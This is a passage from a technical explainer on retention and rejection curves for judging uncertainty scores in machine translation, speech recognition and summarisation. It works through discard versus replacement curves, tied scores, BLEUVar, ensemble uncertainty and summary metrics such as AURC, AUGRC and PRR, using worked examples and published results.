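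A flat stretch means the discarded outputs are about as good as the ones that remain. A curve well below the random line means the uncertainty score tends to be higher for better outputs. Some scores do behave this way, but the cause can also be a confidence score mistakenly sorted as an uncertainty score. Sorting the ten translations in reverse order gives an average of 46 at 50% retention.

Two curves can also cross. Suppose another uncertainty score puts the same ten translations in the order 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20. It separates the better half from the worse half perfectly but has the better half backwards:

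| Retention | Original score | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 70 |
| 30% | 85 | 75 |
| 40% | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 74 | 80 |
| 80% | 66.3 | 68.8 |

The alternative score is better for publishing half the translations, but the original is better if only the best two or three will be published. Which score is better overall depends on which retentions matter.

### Discarding outputs or replacing them

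A *replacement curve* keeps rejected translations in the average and counts them as perfect, instead of dropping them as the curves described so far do. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses this method for translation and speech recognition. It takes the model's best output for each input, replaces the outputs with human references one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average sentence score of the mixture.

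It is easiest to work with errors here. Let $e_{(i)} = 100 - q_{(i)}$ be the error of the $i$-th most certain translation. Replaced translations have an error of zero, so only the retained ones contribute, but the sum is divided by all $N$ outputs:

$$E\!\left(\frac{k}{N}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}$$

The ten errors are 10, 20, 15, 60, 25, 30, 40, 70, 50 and 80, which add up to 400.

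| Retention | Total retained error | Average error of retained outputs (discard) | Total divided by ten (replacement) | Replacement, oracle | Replacement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | 45 | 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 40% | 105 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 7 | 16 |
| 50% | 130 | 26 | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 270 | 33.8 | 27 | 25 | 32 |
| 100% | 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

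Random rejection now gives a straight line that slopes down instead of a flat one, because each replacement removes a tenth of the total error on average. The replacement curve falls towards zero whatever the uncertainty score is. Even with the backwards ordering, the error is 27 at 50% retention, down from 40 at full retention. A replacement curve is therefore evidence that the score works only if it falls below the line for random rejection.

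The replacement error is the discard error multiplied by the retention, so at 50% it is 26 × 0.5 = 13. Both versions therefore give the same ranking of two scores at any given retention, and the two scores' curves cross at the same places in both. In a replacement curve, each output adds its own error divided by $N$, wherever it comes in the order. The confident 40 therefore makes one steep step of 6 points without changing the size of later steps, and the dip disappears. In the discard curve, the same translation has a large effect on the average when few outputs remain and a small one when many do. This difference affects the area under the curve.

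The discard curve is for a system that withholds the rejected outputs. If a publisher prints only the most certain half of the translations, the printed half scores 74. The replacement curve is for a system that passes the rejected outputs to a person. If a translator redoes the other half, the whole set scores 87, which is an error of 13. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test sets for weather prediction, translation and self-driving cars, describes the second kind of system as a model that can consult a human in difficult situations.

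The score of 87 depends on the human translations being perfect. In Malinin and Gales's experiments they are, because each replacement is the reference that BLEU compares against. A translator working from scratch would choose different words and score well below 100, so the replacement curve overstates the BLEU that a model and translator would get together. The curve also leaves out the translator's cost.

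When outputs are either right or wrong, the replacement curve can also be interpreted without involving a human. Traub and colleagues call its height the generalized risk and interpret it as the probability that an output is wrong and the system accepts it. The discard curve gives the probability that an accepted output is wrong. If a system accepts 50 of 100 answers and 10 of those 50 are wrong, the first probability is 10% and the second is 20%. The 20% is the relevant figure for a patient who has received an accepted diagnosis. Traub and colleagues argue that the 10% is the better basis for judging a method as a whole, because it covers every incoming case.

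The gap between the oracle curve and the random line depends on how the errors are distributed. In Malinin and Gales's speech experiments on recorded audiobooks, 55–75% of the transcripts had a word error rate of at most 10%, and a few had far higher rates. Replacing those few removes much of the total error, so the oracle curve drops steeply. In their translation experiments, BLEU scores were spread over the whole range, and even the oracle was not much better than random. The speech model transcribed recordings of meetings badly, and the oracle curve for those recordings was much like the one for translation, so the difference isn't inherent to the two tasks.

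Malinin and colleagues also note that if most errors are similar in size, the replacement curve mainly reflects how good the model is, and the order of the outputs hardly matters. So they added an *F1-retention curve*, which plots F1 against the share of outputs retained. An output is acceptable if its error is below a threshold, and retaining an output counts as predicting that it is acceptable. F1 combines the share of retained outputs that are acceptable with the share of acceptable outputs that are retained. If a quality of at least 70 is acceptable, five of the ten translations qualify, and F1 is 0.33 at 10% retention, peaks at 0.91 at 60%, and ends at 0.67. The peak is informative, but this curve needs an arbitrary threshold, which other retention curves avoid.

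### Tied scores

The formulas above assume that no two outputs have the same uncertainty score, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) makes explicit. This is usually true of log-probabilities, but not of confidence that a model states in words. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-32B to classify the sentences in SST-2, a sentiment test, and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

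Suppose the model in our example states a confidence of 95% for the first five translations, 90% for the next three and 80% for the last two. The score then defines only three points on the curve: 60 at full retention, 66.3 at 80% retention and 74 at 50% retention. A program that follows the algorithm will draw ten points, because sorting has to put tied outputs in some order. The curve can start anywhere from 40 to 90, depending on which of the five translations tied at 95% is sorted first.

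Many sorting routines leave items with tied scores in the order of the file. If the test file lists easy sentences before hard ones, the curve will rise within a tied group even though the score doesn't distinguish those sentences. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found an existing program that treated every tied output as a separate step, which added considerable noise to the curve.

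One remedy is to average over all orders within a tied group, as Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, did for the error rate of an image classifier. If $m$ outputs with a total quality of $S$ rank above the group, and the group's average quality is $g$, then retaining $j$ outputs from the group gives an expected average of

$$\frac{S + j\,g}{m + j}$$

At 60% retention, one of the three translations with a stated confidence of 90% remains. The average quality of those three is 53.3, so the expected average of the retained set is (370 + 53.3) / 6 = 70.6. Below 50% retention, the curve is flat at 74 because the top five translations all have the same score.

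Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing steps instead. Between two thresholds, the curve keeps its value at the threshold that retains more outputs, so its height at 60% retention is 66.3, the same as at 80%. They call this the correct method, but I think the choice depends on the system being modelled. Steps describe a system that can only apply a threshold, while averaging describes one that chooses randomly among tied outputs to meet a quota.

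Joining the three points with straight lines is common but suits neither system. It gives 71.4 at 60% retention, above both other values. It causes a larger problem at the left-hand end, where Merdjanovska and colleagues follow a convention that sets accuracy to 100% when the system rejects everything. A straight line from the last real point, 74 at 50% retention, to 100 at zero retention would give 87 at 25%, a value the data don't support.

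The choice between straight lines and steps can reverse a comparison. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five confidence measures on four classification tasks and summarised each accuracy-rejection curve by the area under it. One measure, the share of four sampled answers that agree, can take only a few values. It ranked first with straight lines (area 0.808) and last with steps (0.683). The probability of the answer token, which has almost no ties, scored 0.723 both ways.

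The curve has no agreed value at zero retention, because an average over no outputs is undefined. Gogulapati leaves it undefined, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* extends the last defined value to the edge of the plot. The same paper describes a program that let the error drop to zero after the last threshold, which rewarded scores that tied many outputs for the top rank.

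Replacement curves avoid most of this trouble. Their error at zero retention really is zero, and a straight line across a tied group exactly matches the average over all orderings of the group, because each tied output adds the same expected error. At 60% retention, the line and the average both give 17.7.

### Sentence scores and corpus scores

The algorithm averages one quality score per output, but translation researchers usually report *corpus BLEU*. This metric adds up the matching runs of words over all the sentences and divides by the total number of runs, instead of averaging sentence scores, so long sentences count for more.

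A simplified version that counts only single words shows what this does to the curve. Take three translations:

| Translation | Matching words | Total words | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

The mean of the sentence scores is 0.45, while the corpus score is 20/55, or 0.36. Translation C has the lowest sentence score, but discarding it raises the corpus score only to 19/50, or 0.38. Discarding B raises it to 10/15, or 0.67, because B is long and contributes most of the unmatched words.

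With a corpus score, sorting by sentence quality no longer gives the oracle curve. A sentence's contribution depends on which others remain, and the best set at one retention need not contain the best set at a lower one, so there may be no single order that is best at every retention. Finding the true optimum means searching through subsets. There are 252 ways to keep five translations out of ten, and a test set of 3,000 has far too many subsets to check. The evaluator can still draw the curve for an uncertainty score by recomputing corpus BLEU at every retention, but has no simple upper bound to compare it with.

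The random replacement curve also changes. Malinin and Gales point out that it is straight only if the overall error is a linear function of the individual errors, which corpus BLEU is not. They reported corpus BLEU for overall model quality but used mean sentence BLEU for the curves. Malinin and colleagues also reported corpus BLEU for overall quality, but based their curves on GLEU, a metric similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences.

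Averaging sentence scores gives a three-word sentence as much weight as a forty-word one, and sentence BLEU is erratic on short sentences, where changing a single word can break most of the matching runs. Word error rate can likewise be averaged over transcripts or computed by dividing the total number of edits by the total number of words. Either method is defensible, but curves drawn with different methods are not comparable.

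### Scores that change the output

All curves for the same set of outputs meet at full retention, because no outputs have been discarded and their order does not matter. If two curves differ at that point, the methods behind them produced different outputs.

In Xiao and colleagues' translation experiments, the choice of uncertainty score affected which translation was delivered. Two of the three scores, the beam score and a sequence probability averaged over several random versions of the network, rate the same beam-search translation. The third, BLEUVar, compares translations from those random versions, and the method then delivers the one that disagrees least with the others. In the English–Vietnamese experiment, the curves for the first two scores end at the same height, while the BLEUVar curve ends at a different height. Traub and colleagues note that the choice of confidence score generally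 affects the classifier too, for instance when a score requires training the network differently.

Suppose a second method's translations average 63 at full retention and 75 at 50% retention. The ten translations in our example average 60 and 74. The second method's curve is higher at both points, so it is the better choice for someone who wants good translations. But discarding half the outputs raises its average by 12 points, compared with 14 in our example, so its lead comes from better translations, not from a better uncertainty score.

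The cleanest way to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the outputs is to have every score rank the same outputs. For example, one could use BLEUVar only to rank the beam-search translations. Where a method's score and outputs can't be separated, each curve needs random and oracle curves computed from its own outputs.

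## Experiments in translation and speech recognition

Xiao and colleagues introduced the retention curve to text generation because they wanted a translation model to detect sentences unlike its training data, so that a person could translate them instead. In the same year, Malinin and Gales ran a broader study of translation and speech recognition. The two studies largely agree about ordinary input, but their results for input in the wrong language seem to conflict.

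### Three scores for a translation

Training produces one set of weights for a network, although many others would fit the training data about as well. These alternatives should give similar outputs on familiar input but may give very different ones on unfamiliar input. Xiao and colleagues sampled some of them using Monte Carlo dropout, the method from the eye-disease benchmark that switches off random parts of a network. They applied it to a Transformer, the standard architecture for translation.

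The *beam score* is the log-probability that the ordinary network, run without dropout, gives its own translation, with a mild correction for length. The *sequence probability* rates the same translation, but averages its probability over several dropout networks before taking the logarithm. Even if half the networks give a translation almost no probability, the average is still about half of what the other networks give it.

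*BLEUVar* compares translations with each other. The variance of a number is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. One can't subtract a sentence from another, but 1 − BLEU can serve as the distance between them. Each of $N$ dropout networks therefore translates the sentence by beam search, giving $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, and BLEUVar averages the squared distances:

$$\text{BLEUVar} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl(1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\bigr)^2$$

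Each pair counts in both directions because BLEU gives a slightly different value when the two sentences swap places.

One German sentence in the test set means "Essentially, vegan dishes are for everyone." Suppose one dropout network translates it as A, "Basically vegan dishes are for everyone.", and two others as B, "Basically vegan dishes are there for everyone." B has eight tokens, counting the full stop, and seven of them occur in A, as do five of its seven pairs of neighbouring tokens, three of its six triples and one of its five runs of four. The BLEU score of B against A is the geometric mean of these four fractions, 0.50. Scoring A against B gives a mean of 0.59, which is reduced to 0.52 by a penalty because A is shorter.

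| Comparison | Times counted | BLEU | (1 − BLEU)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with the other B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B against A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| A against B | 2 | 0.52 | 0.235 |

The average over the six comparisons is 0.16, all of it due to the word "there". That word barely changes the meaning, so BLEUVar counts harmless rewording as uncertainty. In the experiment, the sampled translations of this sentence were all acceptable or nearly so, but its BLEUVar was still 3,122 on a scale that runs to 9,000 for ten samples. That is above the average for German sentences of any length.

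### German, parliamentary debates and Dutch

Xiao and colleagues trained several models and drew retention curves for the three scores in each setting:

| Translation | Training pairs | Test sentences | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 284,000, news commentary | News | BLEUVar, by a wide margin |
| German to English | 284,000, news commentary | European Parliament | BLEUVar, by a wide margin |
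| German to English | 4.6 million | Dutch | BLEUVar |
| German to English | 4.6 million | German and Dutch mixed | BLEUVar, by a wide margin |
| English to German | 4.6 million | News | Beam score, slightly |
| English to German | 50,000 or 100,000 | News | BLEUVar, by a wide margin |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000, TED talks | TED talks | Dropout scores, at low retention |

The parliamentary test was meant to show the effect of a change in subject matter. The beam score's curve became erratic, which is a reason to distrust the score on such text. But BLEUVar also had a large lead on the news sentences, so the change of subject can't fully explain its lead. The small training set probably matters as well.

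Dutch was the extreme case. It shares many words with German, so a Dutch sentence can look plausible to someone who doesn't know either language well, but the model had learned to translate only German. Its output was mostly nonsense. For a sentence about debtor countries, the sampled translations contained fragments such as "rivalrivalrival" and "bankrbankrbankr", different in each sample, and BLEUVar was 8,617. Average BLEUVar by output length was as follows:

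| Words in the output | German input | Dutch input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,580 | 4,772 |
| 11–20 | 1,867 | 5,388 |
| 21–30 | 1,614 | 5,580 |
| 31–40 | 1,508 | 6,039 |
| 41–50 | 1,503 | 6,706 |
| 51 or more | 2,794 | 7,043 |

Even the shortest Dutch sentences had a much higher average than the longest German ones. When Xiao and colleagues mixed 3,000 sentences of each language, the BLEUVar curve below 50% retention almost matched the curve for German alone, so the score had put most of the Dutch in the discarded half. (A mixture like this flatters any score that can tell the two groups apart, because one group contains nearly all the worst translations.)

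For German input, uncertainty was lowest at 21 to 50 words, the range that contains 54% of the training sentences. To check that BLEUVar wasn't just a roundabout measure of length, Xiao and colleagues compared it with two controls on the German test set. One kept the shortest outputs and the other kept outputs at random. BLEU for the retained translations was:

| Retention | Shortest kept | Random | BLEUVar |
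|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.62 | 32.06 | 42.87 |
| 30% | 31.48 | 31.93 | 41.28 |
| 40% | 32.38 | 32.26 | 39.39 |

Keeping the shortest outputs was worse than chance at 20% and 30% retention and about equal to it at 40%. BLEUVar was almost 11 points better than chance at 20%, so length can't account for its success. But the table doesn't include the beam score, so it doesn't show that a user needs BLEUVar to get this improvement.

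### Where the plain beam score was enough

The English-to-German results, which Xiao and colleagues put in an appendix, suggest that a user often doesn't need dropout. With 4.6 million training pairs and ordinary news sentences, the beam score did slightly better than both dropout scores. It still did better when they used five times as many dropout samples, although the extra samples helped BLEUVar more than the sequence probability.

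When Xiao and colleagues cut the same training set to 50,000 or 100,000 pairs, BLEUVar performed best. On English to Vietnamese, the dropout scores outperformed the beam score only when 20% or less of the translations were retained, and BLEUVar improved markedly with more samples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little data has not learned enough to fully cover even test sentences from the same domain.

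The beam score is a by-product of translating the sentence once, while BLEUVar with ten samples takes ten beam searches. These results suggest that the extra computation is worthwhile when training data are scarce or the input may be unusual, but not when a well-trained model translates text similar to its training data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble

Malinin and Gales used separately trained models instead of dropout. They trained ten large Transformers to translate English to German and another ten to translate English to French, each from a different random initialization. They also trained six speech recognition models on LibriSpeech, which contains 960 hours of people reading books aloud.

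Their scores separate two reasons for being uncertain. *Data uncertainty* comes from the task, for instance when a sentence has several good translations. *Knowledge uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the models have learned, and appears as disagreement between them. Suppose two models choose between two possible outputs:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the models | Difference |
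|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The entropy of the average, called the *total uncertainty*, is the same in both rows. The difference in the last column is the knowledge uncertainty, which is zero when both models spread their probability over the answers in the same way and large when each puts nearly all of its probability on a different answer.

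For whole sentences, there are far too many possible outputs to compute these entropies exactly, so Malinin and Gales tried two kinds of estimate. The *chain-rule* estimate averages the entropy over the whole vocabulary at every step. The *joint-sequence* estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the ensemble actually chose. When it covers just the single best output $y$ of $L$ tokens, it reduces to

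$$-\frac{1}{L} \ln P(y \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the probability under the combined ensemble. Despite the elaborate derivation, this is just the length-normalised log-probability with its sign flipped.

They also introduced a new measure of disagreement, *reverse mutual information*. For a single output and $M$ models, it is the average gap between the ensemble's log-probability and each model's:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{L} \ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_m(y \mid x)}$$

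It needs only one beam search by the combined ensemble, whereas BLEUVar needs a separate search for every model.

### Why translation scored lower than speech

To compare the scores, Malinin and Gales summarised each replacement curve by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the share of the gap between the random and oracle curves that a score closes. A PRR of 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. The results, in per cent, were:

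| Test set | Total, joint-sequence | Total, chain-rule | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear recordings | 65.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 71.7 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Recorded meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 63.5 |
| English to German | 45.8 | 28.1 | 28.9 |
| English to French | 39.0 | 25.9 | 32.4 |

The length-normalised log-probability was the best score in every row, with the largest advantage in translation. This fits the finding that the beam score was enough for a well-trained model on ordinary text. Malinin and Gales explain that the chain-rule estimate also reflects words the model didn't choose. Many words can be acceptable at a given point in a translation, so high entropy there is weak evidence that the chosen word is bad. For the same reason, including more candidates from the beam made little difference or made the results worse.

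Length normalisation mattered a great deal. On the meetings, where utterances average only seven words, it raised the joint-sequence score's PRR from 26.6% to 66.8%. A model can rank its errors well even when it makes many of them, as the ensemble did on the meetings, where its word error rate was about 50%.

Malinin and Gales attribute the lower values for translation to BLEU, which can be low even when a translation is good. If the model is rightly confident in a good paraphrase, the curve counts it as a confident mistake. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the model translated a sentence as "Nevada has already completed a pilot project", and every dropout sample was identical. The translation is fine, but its BLEU was only 70.7 because the reference ended with "a pilot".

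This explanation is plausible, but Malinin and Gales didn't test it. They note that a comparison with human ratings of the translations would be better but more expensive. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gap between 45.8% and 65.9% comes from BLEU and how much from scores that are worse at finding bad translations.

### Foreign input and the copy-through effect

Malinin and Gales also fed unusual input to the English–German ensemble and measured how well each score separated it from ordinary English news. AUROC here is the probability that a random unusual sentence gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance. They included BLEUVar, computed from the translations of the ten models:

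| Input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information | BLEUVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of books read aloud | 74.1 | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| English with the words shuffled | 82.7 | 96.5 | 80.8 |
| French | 21.7 | 79.6 | 46.8 |
| German | 34.9 | 89.2 | 36.1 |

On French and German, total uncertainty performed far below chance because the models were usually more confident about a foreign sentence than about an English one. Malinin and Gales examined the output and found that the ensemble was copying the input word for word with high confidence, which they call the *copy-through effect*. In a test set that mixed English and French, filtering by total uncertainty would tend to discard the English sentences and keep the French ones.

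They confirmed the cause by choosing the output themselves and measuring the probability the models gave it. When the source was German and the chosen output was its English translation, total uncertainty detected the foreign sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.9%. When the output was the same German sentence as the source, the AUROC fell to 11.3%. The models therefore give unusual probabilities to foreign text, except when the output copies the source.

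BLEUVar, which had separated Dutch from German so clearly, was below chance on both languages here. The likely reason is that the two groups' models failed in different ways. The model of Xiao and colleagues garbled Dutch differently on every run, so its samples had little in common. Ten models that all copy the same French sentence produce ten identical outputs, and BLEUVar is then zero. BLEUVar measures whether the outputs vary, and unfamiliar input raises it only if the model responds inconsistently. The studies also differ in language pair and in using dropout or separate models, so neither result shows how BLEUVar would do on another system. (Copying German is arguably the right response for a model that is supposed to produce German. Copying French isn't.)

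Reverse mutual information performed better because models can produce the same copy but assign it different probabilities. But when Malinin and Gales gave German to the English–French ensemble, its AUROC was only 67.8%, and that of total uncertainty fell to 14.5%. Length normalisation is very useful for finding bad translations, but when the English–German ensemble was given French, removing it raised the AUROC of total uncertainty from 21.7% to 50.9%. Malinin and Gales suspect that a long copy is likely to go wrong at some token, and that averaging over the sentence hides this.

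Speech recognition did not have this problem, because a model that turns sound into text cannot copy its input. The English speech models' uncertainty was high on French speech, with an AUROC of at least 99% for both kinds of score.

The best score therefore depends on the task. The probability of the output beat reverse mutual information, 45.8% to 28.9%, at ranking ordinary English to German translations by quality, but was much worse at detecting foreign input. Detection also works with an ensemble that takes less compute to train. With ten checkpoints saved late in a single training run, reverse mutual information reached an AUROC of 73.2% on French and 82.3% on German, about seven points below the separately trained models.

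### BLEUVar for summaries

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Should We Trust This Summary?*, applied BLEUVar to two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS. They turned dropout on, sampled 10 or 20 summaries of each text, and added the division by $N(N-1)$ so that values from different numbers of samples are comparable. They then discarded the most uncertain summaries. For PEGASUS with 20 samples, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose by the following percentages of its initial value:

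| Test set | 25% discarded | 50% discarded | 75% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles, one-sentence summaries | 8.0 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles, bullet points | 4.6 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Emails, subject lines | 18.7 | 36.0 | 58.4 |

All the curves rose, so BLEUVar clearly identifies poor summaries. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas suggest that the rise is smaller for the CNN and Daily Mail articles because their summaries reuse more of the original wording. But the three rises aren't directly comparable. The emails' subject lines average four words, so a single word can change ROUGE a lot, and when quality varies widely, any uncertainty score can produce a larger rise. Oracle curves would have shown the largest possible rise on each test set.

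The experiment also has no curve for the model's own probability. Given the results for translation, this comparison matters most, because BLEUVar requires generating 10 or 20 extra summaries per text. *DUAL* (2025) describes a method that uses BLEUVar to choose training data. People write summaries for the texts with the highest BLEUVar, and the model is then trained on them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

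The output's own probability has the same advantage in newer speech models. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's Whisper model to transcribe seven Russian lectures of 20 to 40 minutes. They compared Whisper's token probabilities with two kinds of disagreement: between Whisper and a smaller speech model, and between Whisper's transcripts of the original audio and of a version stretched by a third. Neither kind consistently beat the token probabilities, but with only seven recordings, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for disagreement. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain caught 35% of the wrong ones, seven times what random marking would catch. The paper has no retention curve because it is unclear how to compute a word error rate for a long transcript with some words left out.

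Disagreement can also become a less reliable uncertainty score with more candidates. For most of the six sentence-to-graph programs that Kumar and colleagues tested, PRR fell as the number of candidates from the beam search grew from 3 to 10, and for one it dropped below zero. BLEUVar, by contrast, improved with more samples. This is probably because more dropout runs give a better estimate of the same average, while a wider beam adds candidates that the program itself ranks lower, and their variety is less informative about the top one.

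Several recent methods combine probability and disagreement. CoCoA, for example, multiplies a score for the output's probability by a score for how much the output differs from other samples. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) compares such methods on German–English translation with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One version of CoCoA had PRRs of 0.58 to 0.61, while semantic entropy had about 0.41 for all three models. A method that merges several scores into one ordering had the highest PRRs, 0.61 to 0.64. Semantic entropy describes the whole spread of possible outputs rather than the one the user receives, so its low PRR fits what Malinin and Gales found for the chain-rule estimate.

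*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoCoA to models that start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes. The adapted method compares the final text with the model's own intermediate drafts, so it needs no further samples. It performed nearly as well as the best sampling methods with up to 100 times less extra computation.

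The gap between speech and translation looks less clear-cut than it did in 2020. Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept speech. They compared two scores that come free with the output: the average entropy per token, and perplexity, which ranks outputs in the same order as length-normalised probability. They also trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations, meaning fluent output with no basis in the audio, from the model's *attention*, the weights that determine which parts of the audio and text it draws on at each step. The quality score was a measure of changed meaning for transcripts and XCOMET, a relative of COMET, for translations. The PRRs were:

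| Task | Model | Entropy | Perplexity | Attention classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing parliamentary speeches | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| | Voxtral-3B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Transcribing phone calls | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| | Voxtral-3B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Translating speech | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| | Voxtral-3B | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

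These PRRs cover only the first 10% of rejections, or 30% for the phone calls, so they can't be compared with those of Malinin and Gales. In the table, the free scores do best on noisy phone calls. For Qwen-2-Audio, entropy works about as well on translation as on parliamentary speeches, but for Voxtral-3B it works worse on translation.

The translation results also bear on the theory that BLEU caused the shortfall. XCOMET should rate good paraphrases more accurately than BLEU does, yet the free scores still reach only 0.27 to 0.45, while the classifier reaches 0.66 or more on the same translations with the same quality score. So a good part of the shortfall here must come from the free scores themselves. The classifier does have an advantage, because it was trained on labels based on COMET scores and may have learned some of that metric's quirks. It also transfers badly, since a version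 trained on transcription had PRRs of just 0.30 and 0.16 on translation, below entropy for both models.

Waldendorf and colleagues give an example of an error that cannot be detected from entropy. A speaker in the European Parliament thanked a commissioner on behalf of the Council, but Voxtral-3B wrote a stock greeting to the president, the commissioner and the members. The average entropy of this invented sentence was 0.09, slightly below the typical value of about 0.10 for these recordings. As with the copied French sentences, the output was wrong but easy for the model to predict, so a retention curve that discards the highest-entropy outputs first would include it until late.

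## Reducing a curve to one number

A benchmark that compares a dozen uncertainty scores on several test sets has too many curves to print, so researchers usually summarize each curve as an area. The common summaries come from either the discard curve or the replacement curve. They differ in whether they use the random and oracle curves as reference points, and in how much of the curve they cover.

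### Areas and ratios

Let $e_{(i)}$ again be the error of the $i$-th most certain of $N$ outputs. The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, is the average height of the discard curve when the vertical axis shows error:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}$$

Lower is better. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is the same quantity in terms of accuracy, so it equals 1 − AURC. *Excess AURC* subtracts the AURC of the oracle ordering:

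$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}$$

Traub and colleagues credit both AURC and excess AURC to the 2018 paper *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Their own proposal, the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* or AUGRC, is the area under the replacement curve:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}$$

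For the ten translations used earlier to build the curves, with errors on a scale of 0 to 100, the areas are:

| | Uncertainty score | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (discard curve) | 25.7 | 23.2 | 40 |
| AUGRC (replacement curve) | 16.7 | 15.5 | 22 |

The excess AURC is 2.5, and the area under the quality curve is 100 − 25.7 = 74.3.

None of these numbers is easy to judge on its own, because the best and worst plausible values depend on the test set. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which summarised the translation and speech results above, puts them on a common scale. As a formula, it is

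$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{score}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where $A$ is an area under an error curve.

The formula doesn't specify which curve to use. With the discard curve, the ten translations give (40 − 25.7) / (40 − 23.2) = 0.85. With the replacement curve, they give (22 − 16.7) / (22 − 15.5) = 0.82. Averaging the discard curve only over retentions from 50% to 100% gives 0.79.

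All three versions are called PRR. Malinin and Gales used the replacement curve, while Waldendorf and colleagues use the discard curve. Vazhentsev and colleagues also use the discard curve in their study of diffusion language models, but stop at 50% rejection. A PRR from 2020 and one from 2026 may therefore measure different things even if the task and the quality score are the same.

### The link to AUROC

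When every output is either right or wrong, AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC. If we draw two outputs at random and retain every output at least as certain as the second, AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and retained, because drawing the second at random averages over all thresholds.

This can happen in two ways. The first output may be wrong and the second right, which has probability $(1-\text{acc})\,\text{acc}$, where acc is the model's accuracy. The wrong output is then retained if it is the more certain of the two. AUROC is the probability of the opposite, so this has probability $1-\text{AUROC}$. Or both may be wrong, which has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, and the first is then the more certain half the time. Adding the two cases gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derived by integration:

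$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

(They also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random outputs are both wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC, because either output can be the wrong one.)

A random score has an AUROC of ½, which makes the AUGRC ½(1 − acc). A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, which leaves only the second term, ½(1 − acc)². Putting these into the definition of PRR gives

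$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\tfrac12(1-\text{acc}) - \text{AUGRC}}{\tfrac12(1-\text{acc}) - \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2} = \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})\,(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12)}{\tfrac12\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})} = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$$

For right/wrong labels, accuracy cancels from the replacement PRR over the full range, leaving 2·AUROC − 1, so an AUROC of 0.5 becomes a PRR of 0. In a finite test set without ties, counting outputs one by one adds (1 − acc)/(2N) to all three areas. This term also cancels, so the identity is exact.

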